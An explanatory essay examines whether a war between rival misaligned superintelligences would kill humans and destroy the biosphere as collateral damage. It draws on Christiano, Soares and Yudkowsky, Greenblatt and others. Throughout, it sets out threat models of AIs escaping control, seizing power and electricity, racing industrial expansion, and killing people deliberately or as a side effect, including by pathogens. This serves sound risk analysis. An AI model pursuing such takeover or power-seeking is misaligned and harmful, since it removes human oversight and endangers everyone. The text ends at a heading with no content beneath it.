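# Would a war between superintelligent AIs destroy humanity and the biosphere as a side effect?

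## What collateral destruction means and when rival superintelligences could exist

Collateral destruction in a war between AIs means killing people and ruining the biosphere as a side effect of the fighting. It could happen on a large scale only if two or more very powerful AIs with different goals existed at about the same time and nobody could restrain them. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely such a war is and whether people would live any longer without one.

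Suppose that two companies are building advanced AI and one is three weeks ahead. Its system escapes human control, acquires money, data centres and robots, and pursues a goal its makers never intended, such as endless mathematical research, which requires ever more computers. Three weeks later, the other company's system escapes with a different goal that also requires energy and hardware. Neither system is hostile to people. But the second draws most of its electricity from a power station that also supplies a city of two million, and the first can destroy that station. If it does, the city's water pumps and hospitals will stop working too. The question is whether a conflict between the two systems would kill people in that city, and eventually people everywhere, as a side effect.

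Both systems in this example are superintelligences, which are AIs far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy and engineering. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Both systems are also misaligned, which means that their goals differ from what their makers intended. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) gives two reasons to expect this. Developers do not specify an AI's goals directly; the AI acquires them through training, which may produce the wrong ones. And almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so even AIs with harmless-sounding goals have something to compete for. An AI takeover occurs if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans.

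Nobody knows when systems like these will exist. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues cite that figure and add that forecasts have since moved earlier quickly, with many experts now expecting human-level AI within a decade. Superintelligence could follow soon after if AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which is known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still require procurement and production. That objection has some force here because an AI needs factories and power plants to fight a war, and those take longer to build than software.

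### Why there might be more than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. It is natural to guess that the first AI to gain real power would use it to stop anyone else from catching up. Whether it could depends largely on the lag time, the delay between the first superintelligence and the next. It also depends on how long the leader needs to reach a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat every rival at little risk. If the leader in the example needs three days, the contest is over before the newcomer exists. If it needs two months, the newcomer has more than five weeks to hide copies of itself, build defences or strike first. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this race between lag, attack and defence into a formal model.)

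Today's leading developers have models of similar capability. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research group's index of AI capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In late November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the same index, as the newsletter writer Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another on its scale, which is modelled on chess ratings. In chess, a 25-point gap means the stronger player can expect to take about 54% of the points.

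Even models that anyone can download are not far behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best such model on 3 December 2026 had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

These figures are the best public evidence on lag time, but they are weak evidence about superintelligence. They track public releases, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a company could be much further ahead than any leaderboard shows. A three-week lead also represents roughly twice the gap in measured ability that it used to, because the top score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. During an intelligence explosion, the same lead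 might represent a far larger gap.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the lag also shrinks as more developers join the race, and some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would eliminate any lead. On this evidence two contenders are a real possibility, but whether the lag is short enough depends on how fast a superintelligence could disarm its rivals, which leaderboards don't measure.

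Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a future in which many AIs share power is safer for humanity, on balance, than one in which a single AI dominates. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes everything, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and that may be enough to protect it. But they add that in a long, indecisive war, humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty". The argument is also much weaker for two AIs than for hundreds. If the chances are independent, the probability that neither of two AIs is friendly is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, compared with a 90% probability that a single AI is unfriendly.

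The presence of rival AIs also doesn't keep humans in charge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a catastrophe in which many misaligned systems of comparable ability compete and cooperate in complicated ways. No single system wins, but humans have still lost if the systems have collectively excluded them from power.

### Which deaths count as collateral

Goldstein defines war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve some goal. A collateral death is a human death that results from such a conflict between AIs but is not the aim of either side. Two other kinds of death are easy to confuse with it.

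An AI might kill people deliberately, because they threaten its hold on power or because its training left it with some preference about humans that it satisfies by killing them.

The other is death from uncontested expansion, in which a single AI with no enemy left builds factories and power plants until the planet is no longer fit for people. *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the claim that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists the main ways people might die in a takeover: the AI's strategy for seizing power kills them, its industrial expansion kills them, or it actively wants them dead. War between AIs is not listed as a separate cause, though the notes do discuss rival AIs that race to expand and cannot coordinate.

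Real cases would be messier than these definitions, and three of them show where the line runs.

Deaths are collateral if the attacker doesn't aim to cause them, even if it foresees them. If an AI fires a missile at a power station to cut off the electricity, knowing that the workers inside will die, their deaths are collateral because the attack would have served the AI just as well if no one had been inside. A superintelligence would foresee so much that a definition excluding every foreseen death would leave almost nothing to call collateral.

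People who help a rival, by contrast, can be deliberate targets. Suppose the newcomer has hired ten thousand engineers to repair its data centres, and the leader kills them. The leader may bear them no ill will and would perhaps have been content to bribe them, but their deaths are deliberate because the attack would have failed if it had missed them. If their families die in the same strikes, those deaths are collateral.

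Starvation in a war economy is the hardest of the three to classify. An AI that covers wheat fields with solar panels to power its weapons factories kills people without firing at anyone. Whether the war is to blame depends on what the AI would have done with the fields in peacetime. If it would have left them alone, the deaths are collateral. If it would have taken them a little later anyway, the war mainly made the deaths happen sooner. Someone who starves in March because of the war, but would have starved in November because of peaceful expansion, loses eight months of life to the war. If an AI cuts off food on purpose to kill a rival's human helpers, the deaths are deliberate.

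Two AIs that race to build but never attack each other are not at war under Goldstein's definition, which requires violence. Any resulting deaths count as deaths from expansion, although the competition may make that expansion faster.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies imagined futures in which AI brings about omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by who, if anyone, intended the killing. If no one did, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, the category depends on whether the intent was held by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first in that order.

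If someone means to kill part of the population and almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman class the whole event as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. As they describe it, when a murder causes a mass killing as collateral damage, the whole mass killing counts as murder.

In the example of the ten thousand engineers, the leader releases a pathogen to kill them, and it spreads and kills nearly everyone on Earth. Critch and Tsimerman would call this intentional omnicide by an AI. Under the definition of collateral death used here, the engineers' deaths are deliberate and the other eight billion or so are collateral. Both descriptions can be correct because the taxonomy classifies events by who is responsible, while the definition classifies each death by what the attacker was aiming at. To judge whether a war between AIs would spill over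 onto people, we need to explain how an attack on ten thousand targets kills eight billion, and calling the whole event "intentional" obscures that spread. If the AIs bombed only machines and people died of the consequences, the two approaches would mostly agree, because without intent to kill humans the deaths would be both unintentional and collateral.

None of the five stories Critch and Tsimerman use to illustrate their categories describes a war between two uncontrolled AIs. The closest describes a war between states whose militaries have programmed "red lines" into fleets of drones. Crossing one line triggers an automatic reply, which crosses another, and the machines can keep fighting while the people die out. In their story of omnicide by AI, the two AIs that take over are allies.

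In human wars, the civilians killed as collateral damage usually belong to one side or the other, so both sides have something to lose. Goldstein notes that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and worries that this would make it harder for AIs and humans to agree on limits in a war with each other. The problem could be worse in a war between AIs, because people might belong to neither side.

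### Four outcomes

People discussing AI war often conflate "many people die", "everyone dies" and "the Earth is destroyed", but evidence for one of these outcomes may not be evidence for another.

A war could kill a very large number of people without causing extinction, which requires that nobody survive. If it killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, 80 million would remain, about as many as now live in Germany. For a takeover in general, Redwood Research estimates about a 25% chance of extinction but expects about 50% of people to die on average, and it says these are rough guesses. The second number is higher because many people also die in the other 75% of futures, where it estimates an average toll of around 35% of the population.

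Biosphere loss is damage that leaves Earth unable to support most present plant and animal life, whether or not some humans survive. Redwood Research describes an AI that cares very slightly about humans and boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter. An AI with only a faint concern for people might do this because feeding and housing them would require a smaller sacrifice than giving up the industrial use of a planet. Without the biosphere, people could not feed themselves for long, so their survival would depend on whoever ran the shelter.

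Humanity could also disappear while the biosphere survives, for example through a disease that infected only humans. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a government attacks a robotics company, a second robotics company responds by releasing pathogens that target people everywhere, and most of humanity dies within months. Such an attack need not harm forests or reefs. An argument against one outcome can therefore be irrelevant to another. If a few thousand people could hold out in bunkers, that would be a good reply to a prediction of extinction, but it would have no bearing on whether the oceans will boil.

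### Why enemies have a reason not to fight

All of this matters only if the AIs fight, and fighting causes losses for them as well. The political scientist Fearon (1995) developed the standard bargaining model of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In the model, two sides want the same prize. They can divide it peacefully or fight for all of it and suffer the losses of fighting.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each AI, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins. The expected value of war is then 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 for each side. The leader and the newcomer should each prefer any peaceful share above 45, so every split between 45/55 and 55/45 is better for both than war. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range.

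If one side wins with probability *p*, and war would cost it *c*₁ and its rival *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both sides do better than fighting under any deal that gives the first side a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. This holds even when one side is stronger. If war would cost each side 5% of the prize, an AI with an 80% chance of winning would accept any share above 75%, and its weaker rival would let it have up to 85%. The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and that neither prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Deals can still fail, and the formula includes only the AIs' own costs, not harm to others, such as a city that loses electricity. But the width of the range always equals the sum of the two sides' costs, so the more a war would hurt the AIs themselves, the more deals would leave both better off than fighting.

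## The view that war between AIs is the likeliest way people would die after a takeover

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover". He made the argument in a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano agrees that a takeover could kill billions, but he thinks the indifference Soares blames is one of the less likely causes.

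### What AIs as a group would gain

Christiano guesses that killing people instead of leaving them alive could gain AIs between a billionth and a trillionth of all the resources they will ever have.

The main drawback of sparing people is delay. AIs that industrialised as fast as they could would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people without meaning to. To keep Earth livable, they would have to hold back, which Christiano guesses would delay them by something more like a month than a year. A month would hardly matter to a civilisation that could use the rest of the universe. If the resources within its reach drain away over ten billion years as distant galaxies recede, it would lose about one part in 120 billion of them by waiting a month, which is within Christiano's range.

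He thinks the other gains from killing people would be even smaller. Burning the world's plants and animals for fuel would speed up development a little, which he calls a rounding error compared with the month. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against a human revolt using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of available resources.

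A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks humanity would pay far more than that for many causes, including the decent treatment of fictional characters. If AIs cared about people even that much, and had no stronger wish that conflicted with human survival, they would leave people alive in peacetime.

### What a few days are worth to one side

An AI can lose more by delaying when it has a rival. If every AI develops a few days faster, the group gains almost nothing in the long run, but if only one does, it can end up with a much larger share of the total power or resources. This extra share is the relative gain from speed, and an AI can win it even when the total is unchanged.

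Christiano gives no figures for this step, but a simple model shows how large the gain could be. Two AIs have industries of equal size, made up of robots and factories that build more robots and factories. Both industries double every *T* days. One AI stops building for *d* days to avoid poisoning a region full of people, while the other carries on and grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). The AI that paused is left with this share of the combined total:

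share = 1 / (1 + 2^(*d*/*T*))

With a doubling time of one week, a three-day pause lets the rival grow by 35%, and the paused AI's share falls from 50% to about 43%. After a 30-day pause, the rival is almost twenty times larger.

| Doubling time | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 43% | 5% |
| One month | 48% | 33% |
| One year | 49.9% | 48.6% |

Resuming work doesn't undo the loss, because both industries then grow at the same rate again and the ratio between them stays where the pause left it.

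The result depends only on how long the pause is relative to the doubling time. This matters because people disagree about how long the pause would have to be. Christiano notes that those who expect explosively fast AI progress should think keeping Earth livable would take a pause of hours or days. But industry would presumably double faster in such a world too, so a pause of a few hours might sacrifice as large a share as a month's pause would in a slower one.

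AIs as a group would lose only a billionth of their resources in a 30-day pause, but an AI that paused while an equal rival kept growing would lose far more. If industry doubles every week, its share would fall by 45 percentage points, which is 450 million times as much. Even if industry takes a year to double, its share would fall by 1.4 points, or 14 million times as much. An AI might be willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive. That is a thousand times more than it needs to give up in peacetime, but far too little when it has an equal rival, even if industry grows slowly. So the argument doesn't require AIs that care nothing about people, which is its main advantage over the claim that AIs would kill everyone out of indifference.

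### How both sides reach a result that neither wants

Suppose each AI values all the resources at 100 and the survival of humanity at 1. The doubling time is one week, and keeping Earth livable takes a 30-day pause. If both AIs pause, each gets half the resources and people live, which is worth 51 to each. If both race, each still gets half but people die, which is worth 50 to each.

If only one pauses, it ends up with 5 and its rival with 95. People probably die anyway, because one AI industrialising at full speed may be enough to ruin the climate. Each AI does better by racing, since it gets 95 instead of 51 if its rival pauses, and 50 instead of 5 if its rival races. So both race, and each ends up one point worse off than if both had paused. An agreement to go slowly would fix this, but neither would lose much if the talks failed.

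Redwood Research describes the same mechanism, but as an exception. It claims that AIs with a faint concern for people would usually keep industrial growth from killing them, unless several AIs are in a massive industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each have to give up a substantial fraction of their resources to protect people. It also notes that if some AIs want fast growth, those that don't would have to make a deal with them or fight them to prevent it.

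This calculation does not require the AIs to fight. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, people die because of economic expansion rather than war. Robots come to dominate the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Food runs short, and within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects. Christiano writes about AIs that need to grow quickly to win a war, but his reasoning about shares applies just as well to rivals that compete to grow without fighting. Some of the danger he attributes to conflict would therefore remain if the AIs never attacked each other.

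### Seizing what people already have

An AI at war could also grow by taking resources from people. In the example of the two companies' systems, the newcomer might take all the electricity from the power station it shares with the city of two million.

An AI would be most tempted to seize people's industry early on. If its own industry is only as large as what it could seize, the seizure would double it and, against an equal rival, raise its share of their combined industry from 50% to 67%. Ten doublings later, seizing the same amount would add only 0.1% to its industry. Land may be an exception, because it becomes scarcer as industry spreads. Damage to the climate, by contrast, grows as industry grows. People might therefore lose their electricity and factories in the first weeks of a war, and a livable climate only later.

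Christiano makes a related point about weak AIs, those not yet far stronger than humanity. Such an AI might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only reliable way to make them harmless. He considers this basically the same argument, with humanity as the rival instead of another AI. A mature AI civilisation would need few resources to keep itself safe from people, but that safety may be vital to an AI that could still lose to them.

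Most of those deaths would be deliberate rather than collateral. But a war between weaker AIs could also be more dangerous for bystanders, because an AI that still depends on human engineers and a human power grid gives its enemy a reason to attack both. Redwood Research also points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic.

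### When speed stops paying

The figures in the table assume two equal rivals, steady exponential growth, and a pause as the only way to protect people. They matter only if a larger share of industry brings a lasting gain.

Rivals may not be equal. Suppose the leader in the example began building three weeks before the newcomer, from the same starting size, and industry doubles every week. The leader is then eight times larger and holds 89% of the total. A three-day pause would reduce its share to 86%, which it could probably accept, but a 30-day pause would reduce it to 29% and make it the smaller side. So the pressure to race is greatest when the contenders are close in size. Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano thinks it could, so he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources.

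Growth also has to stop somewhere, and whether a pause has a lasting effect depends on whether the territory has already been divided. Suppose the two AIs have each taken half, with room for an industry 1,000 times its present size. With a one-week doubling time, the AI that never paused fills its half in about ten weeks. The one that paused for 30 days needs about fourteen, and then they are equal again, so the pause does not permanently reduce its share. If nobody has claimed the territory, the faster AI can take most of it first, and its lead becomes permanent because the other has too little room left to catch up.

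Even with divided territory, the AI that paused is in danger for a month. In week ten it has about a twentieth of its rival's industry, and the rival could break the agreement and attack. The smaller AI doesn't need to keep up if it can still destroy enough of the larger one's industry to make an attack not worthwhile, much as a small country with nuclear weapons can deter a large one.

Instead of pausing to protect people, an AI could accept permanent restrictions, such as limits on pollution, which would put it further behind the longer the race went on. If they lowered its growth rate by 5%, its share would fall to 41% by the time its rival had doubled ten times, and to 20% after forty doublings. But an AI that could build at full speed far away from people, without harming the climate, could spare them while barely weakening its position.

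### States in the same race

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the independent researcher Shulman applies similar reasoning to countries. If a country's robotic industry doubles twelve times in a year, it ends the year 4,096 times larger. A rival that acquires the same technology a year later may find the first country's machines already on the Moon and the asteroids and be far too weak to remove them.

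Shulman thinks such a gap could last indefinitely, even after both countries had equally good AI. Once robots do all the work, natural resources limit an economy, and whoever took them first still has them. Most of those resources are unclaimed today. He points out that most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, outside any state's territory. If he is right, the real world is closer to the case in which speed brings a permanent gain than to the case in which the rivals have already divided everything.

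He also doubts that nuclear deterrence would protect the slower side. A country with a vastly larger industry could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage stored nuclear weapons. It might disarm its rival with few casualties on either side. Its leaders might have even fewer moral qualms about outgrowing a rival, because they would not have to attack anyone.

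How much of this applies depends on the doubling time, and Shulman thinks the energy supply could eventually double in about a month. The best solar panels in the sunniest places already take about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them. Solar power cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and costs around $1 now, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement. He adds that duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in a couple of days, so physics allows very fast growth.

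The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy that has to build chip factories might need years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. He added that humans take years to learn their skills, whereas a trained AI can be copied in full. This addresses the time needed for training better than the time needed to build factories. The solar figure also spreads the energy used to build a panel factory over years of production, which Shulman acknowledged a country could not do if it were trying to double its output quickly. A one-month doubling time is therefore a forecast that depends on much better technology, and the table's one-week row is even more speculative.

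Shulman hopes that governments would not grow as fast as possible, but he thinks slowing down would require all the great powers to agree. Any of them might want to slow down for safety, but each would be afraid of what would happen if the others didn't.

The interview supports Christiano's claim that speed is an advantage, but not his ranking of the ways people might die, because Shulman mostly discusses states under human control and does not compare causes of death after a takeover. He does say that AIs that took over might expand industry in the same way.

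### What the odds cover

Christiano thinks there is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He has also guessed a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, which implies even odds of mass death if a takeover happens. He warns that such numbers are precise to only about half a significant figure.

None of these figures is for war between AIs alone. The 50% also includes deaths caused by weak AIs that kill in order to prevail, by AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival, and by indifferent AIs, which Christiano considers the least likely cause of the four. An AI's preferences might conflict with human survival if it wanted to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre, or was too impatient to accept a month's delay. If these four causes were the only ones and never overlapped, war between AIs,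 as the most likely, would account for at least a quarter of the total, which puts its probability between 12.5% and nearly 50%. Even this range is rough, because the 50% refers to billions of deaths while the ranking of causes refers to the death of humanity.

The ranking also depends on how likely powerful AIs are to fight, which Christiano doesn't estimate in his comment. He explains why a war would be so dangerous for people nobody was targeting, but not why AIs that could foresee the problem would fail to make a deal. Another commenter in the same discussion compares rival AIs to the colonial powers, which kept fighting one another while they conquered other peoples. That commenter expects the AIs to cooperate in taking power from humans first, and imagines that they would eventually negotiate a peace.

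## The view that people would die whether or not the AIs fought

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think a war between AIs would make little difference to people, because the winner would kill everyone anyway, and so would AIs that never fought. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and in 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided developers build superintelligence with something like current techniques. *Book Review* endorses the claim but adds "probably" before "dies".

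### What an indifferent AI would do with the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that didn't care about people at all could burn living things for fuel. He recalls calculating years ago that burning the biosphere on a square metre of land would give about as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there for ten days. The gain would be small and the AI could make it only once, but it would be worth having as long as the harvest produced more energy than it used. The AI could mine the asteroids as well.

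An AI that wanted far more energy could surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that superintelligences wouldn't leave one. Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

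Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could survive by working for the AIs. According to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that the law didn't stop people from sending horses to the glue factory once there were cars. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the book's online supplement, gives the example of chess, where a human and an AI playing as a team do worse than the AI alone.

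Soares also thinks an AI would kill people because they might build another superintelligence. These deaths would be deliberate, unlike those from energy use. The AI could monitor everyone on Earth instead, but he expects killing them to be easier than catching every attempt by people trying to hide. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

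Christiano estimates that killing people would gain AIs at most a billionth of their resources. This doesn't refute the argument, because an AI that placed no value on people would kill them for even a trillionth. The estimate matters only if AIs care about people a little. Soares accepts that his argument doesn't cover that case, so he needs a separate argument that AIs won't care at all.

### Why several AIs might not help

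Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage before a long fight over resources can develop. In the example of the two companies' systems, suppose the leader disarms the newcomer in three days. Even if industry doubles every week, the race that Christiano fears has barely begun by then. The winner can then expand at any speed, and Soares thinks most people die during that expansion.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives some support for large gaps in ability. It notes that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. This is a reason to expect AIs to far surpass humans, but a weaker reason to expect one AI to far surpass another, because a rival can buy chips too.

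The argument in the book's supplement applies whether one AI wins or several do. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Soares and Yudkowsky call the choice between one dominant AI and several comparable ones "a hard call". (They count any number of copies as one AI if the copies don't seriously compete with each other.) Several AIs might merge, or build a joint successor to pursue a mix of their goals. They might also remain separate and respect one another's property, but Soares and Yudkowsky see no reason for them to recognise anything as belonging to people, just as a farmer doesn't get a reputation among other farmers as a thief for taking his hens' eggs.

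Yudkowsky expects superintelligences that can verify one another's intentions to form a coalition that excludes people, and he expects people to die because they are left out. According to the supplement, two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. People couldn't join on equal terms, because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky's argument also gives a reason to expect peace among the AIs, since rivals that can check each other's promises have less reason to fight.

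*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a related case against trying to stay safe by playing AIs off against one another. Some commenters on Soares's post were less sure. One pointed out that coordination is hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and saw no clear reason why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people, particularly if people had AI tools of their own. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence that another could inspect, so the case for expecting an AI coalition depends on a forecast about technology as well as on game theory.

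A lasting balance between AIs might also leave few resources for people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a fairly stable world of many AIs that compete and cooperate, and raises the possibility that they would copy themselves up to the Malthusian limit, the largest population that the available resources can support. At that limit, an AI could use any field or power station left to people to run more copies.

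### What a war could add

If everyone is certain to die without a war, a war adds no deaths. More generally, suppose a person's chance of dying after a takeover is *p* if the AIs don't fight and *q* if they do. With eight billion people alive, the number of deaths that a war adds, on average, is:

extra deaths = (*q* − *p*) × 8 billion

If *p* is 100%, a war cannot add any expected deaths, but even a little doubt can make the number large. Someone who is 95% sure that people would die anyway should still accept that a war could add as many as 400 million expected deaths. If *p* is 50%, it could add as many as four billion.

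A war could also shorten people's lives even if it didn't increase the number of deaths. If it killed everyone two years earlier than peaceful expansion would have, people would lose 16 billion years of life in total. If they would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, the loss would be 320 billion years.

*q* could in principle even be smaller than *p*. Two AIs that wrecked each other's factories might take years longer to cover the planet, and a side that needed human engineers would have reason to protect them for a while. Neither would help people much if the eventual winner were indifferent to them, since it could rebuild. Soares and his critics therefore most need to settle how large *p* is.

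### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the 2025 notes behind Redwood Research's estimates that 50% of people would die on average and that the chance of extinction is 25%. He agrees with Soares that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks most AIs would have some motive to spare people.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people at around 85%. It might care about them a little because of its training. It might also spare them because someone else would reward it, such as aliens it expects to meet. A more exotic version is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from each source, Greenblatt guessed 60% from trade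 and 40% from the AI's own concern.

He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would still fail. The AI might be so impatient that it wouldn't accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow. Or an AI might never act on such a tiny priority, as human organisations often don't. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

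Greenblatt sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs care about people much more strongly, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. He also accounts for the fact that some AIs may not want to expand quickly, and ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
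|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die; about 30% of people on average |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

If these three chances of extinction were independent, they would combine to about 22%, close to his rounded figure of 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI has rewired them into someone else against their will, but not if they agree to continue as computer simulations of their brains.

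A race between AIs could raise the risk much more than this breakdown suggests, because the breakdown averages over futures with and without one. It also treats a race as only one of three ways in which slight concern might fail. If a race made slight concern useless, only AIs with a strong concern would spare people. Greenblatt gives strong concern a 30% chance, so by his numbers the chance of mass death from expansion would rise from 25% to about 70%. He doesn't make this calculation, and it is no firmer than the guesses behind it, but it shows that a conflict matters much more on his view than on Soares's.

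### Would AIs care even slightly?

The main argument that AIs would care slightly about people is an analogy with people themselves. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* argues that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed. People also care a little about what cows want, which is different from liking how cows look. Greenblatt thinks AIs could easily acquire a similar concern even if their makers made no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful.

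A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the structure of his argument but couldn't put the chance of slight concern above 10–15%. The reader gave 1% to preferences learned in training, another 1% to trade with people in other branches of the quantum multiverse, and 5–10% to present or future trade with aliens. The first estimate was low because making an AI care about actual people, rather than a crude substitute such as simulated humans who praise it all day, would require alignment work to go very well, and in that case the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. On these numbers, even if slight concern always kept people alive, expansion by AIs that wanted to grow would kill people at least 85% of the time. A war could then raise the risk by at most 15 percentage points.

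That reader's point about training is a serious problem for Greenblatt, because the failure that lets an AI take over is also evidence that it didn't learn what its makers wanted. An AI could still learn to care about people a little and about something else far more, so the point isn't decisive. But humans are the only example of a powerful species that spares weaker ones out of kindness, and as another commenter objected, humans evolved under very different conditions.

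Other readers doubted that slight concern for people would lead an AI to give up any resources for them. One pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that preferred a world with people to one without might still prefer an extra galaxy of computers to keeping people. Greenblatt replied that he means a concern strong enough for the AI to give up a billionth of its resources, however large that billionth is. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep people.

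Soares and Yudkowsky make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. They argue that even if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere, just as people who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to conserve people might edit them too.

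Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count an improved copy of humanity as survival. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree partly about which futures count as death. That can't explain all of their disagreement, because Greenblatt also expects many people to survive as themselves.

Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic in the discussion of his notes. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spare people at 35%. He thought trade would be enough 75% of the time, but only if the AIs took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, from about 25% to 35%, and his estimate for something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his other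 estimates stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%. He had called the original notes low-effort, and one reader questioned whether anyone knew enough to put numbers on the subject.

### Deaths before anyone has won

Greenblatt bases his estimate that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people partly on coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's population. He thinks an AI might do better by gaining power gradually, because a massacre could provoke a stronger response. Critics replied that coup leaders need people to govern, while an AI with enough robots doesn't. One argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus, since survivors could launch missiles or build a competing AI.

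This disagreement matters for war because rivals affect how long an AI can wait before acting. An AI with no competitors could spend years making itself indispensable before it moved against anyone. Another reader of the notes pointed out that an AI that fears another will seize power first has a reason to act quickly, even if its plan is riskier and kills more people. Greenblatt's comparison with coups is therefore weakest when there are several contenders, and many people could die before the AIs attacked each other.

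## The view that capable AIs would settle instead of fighting

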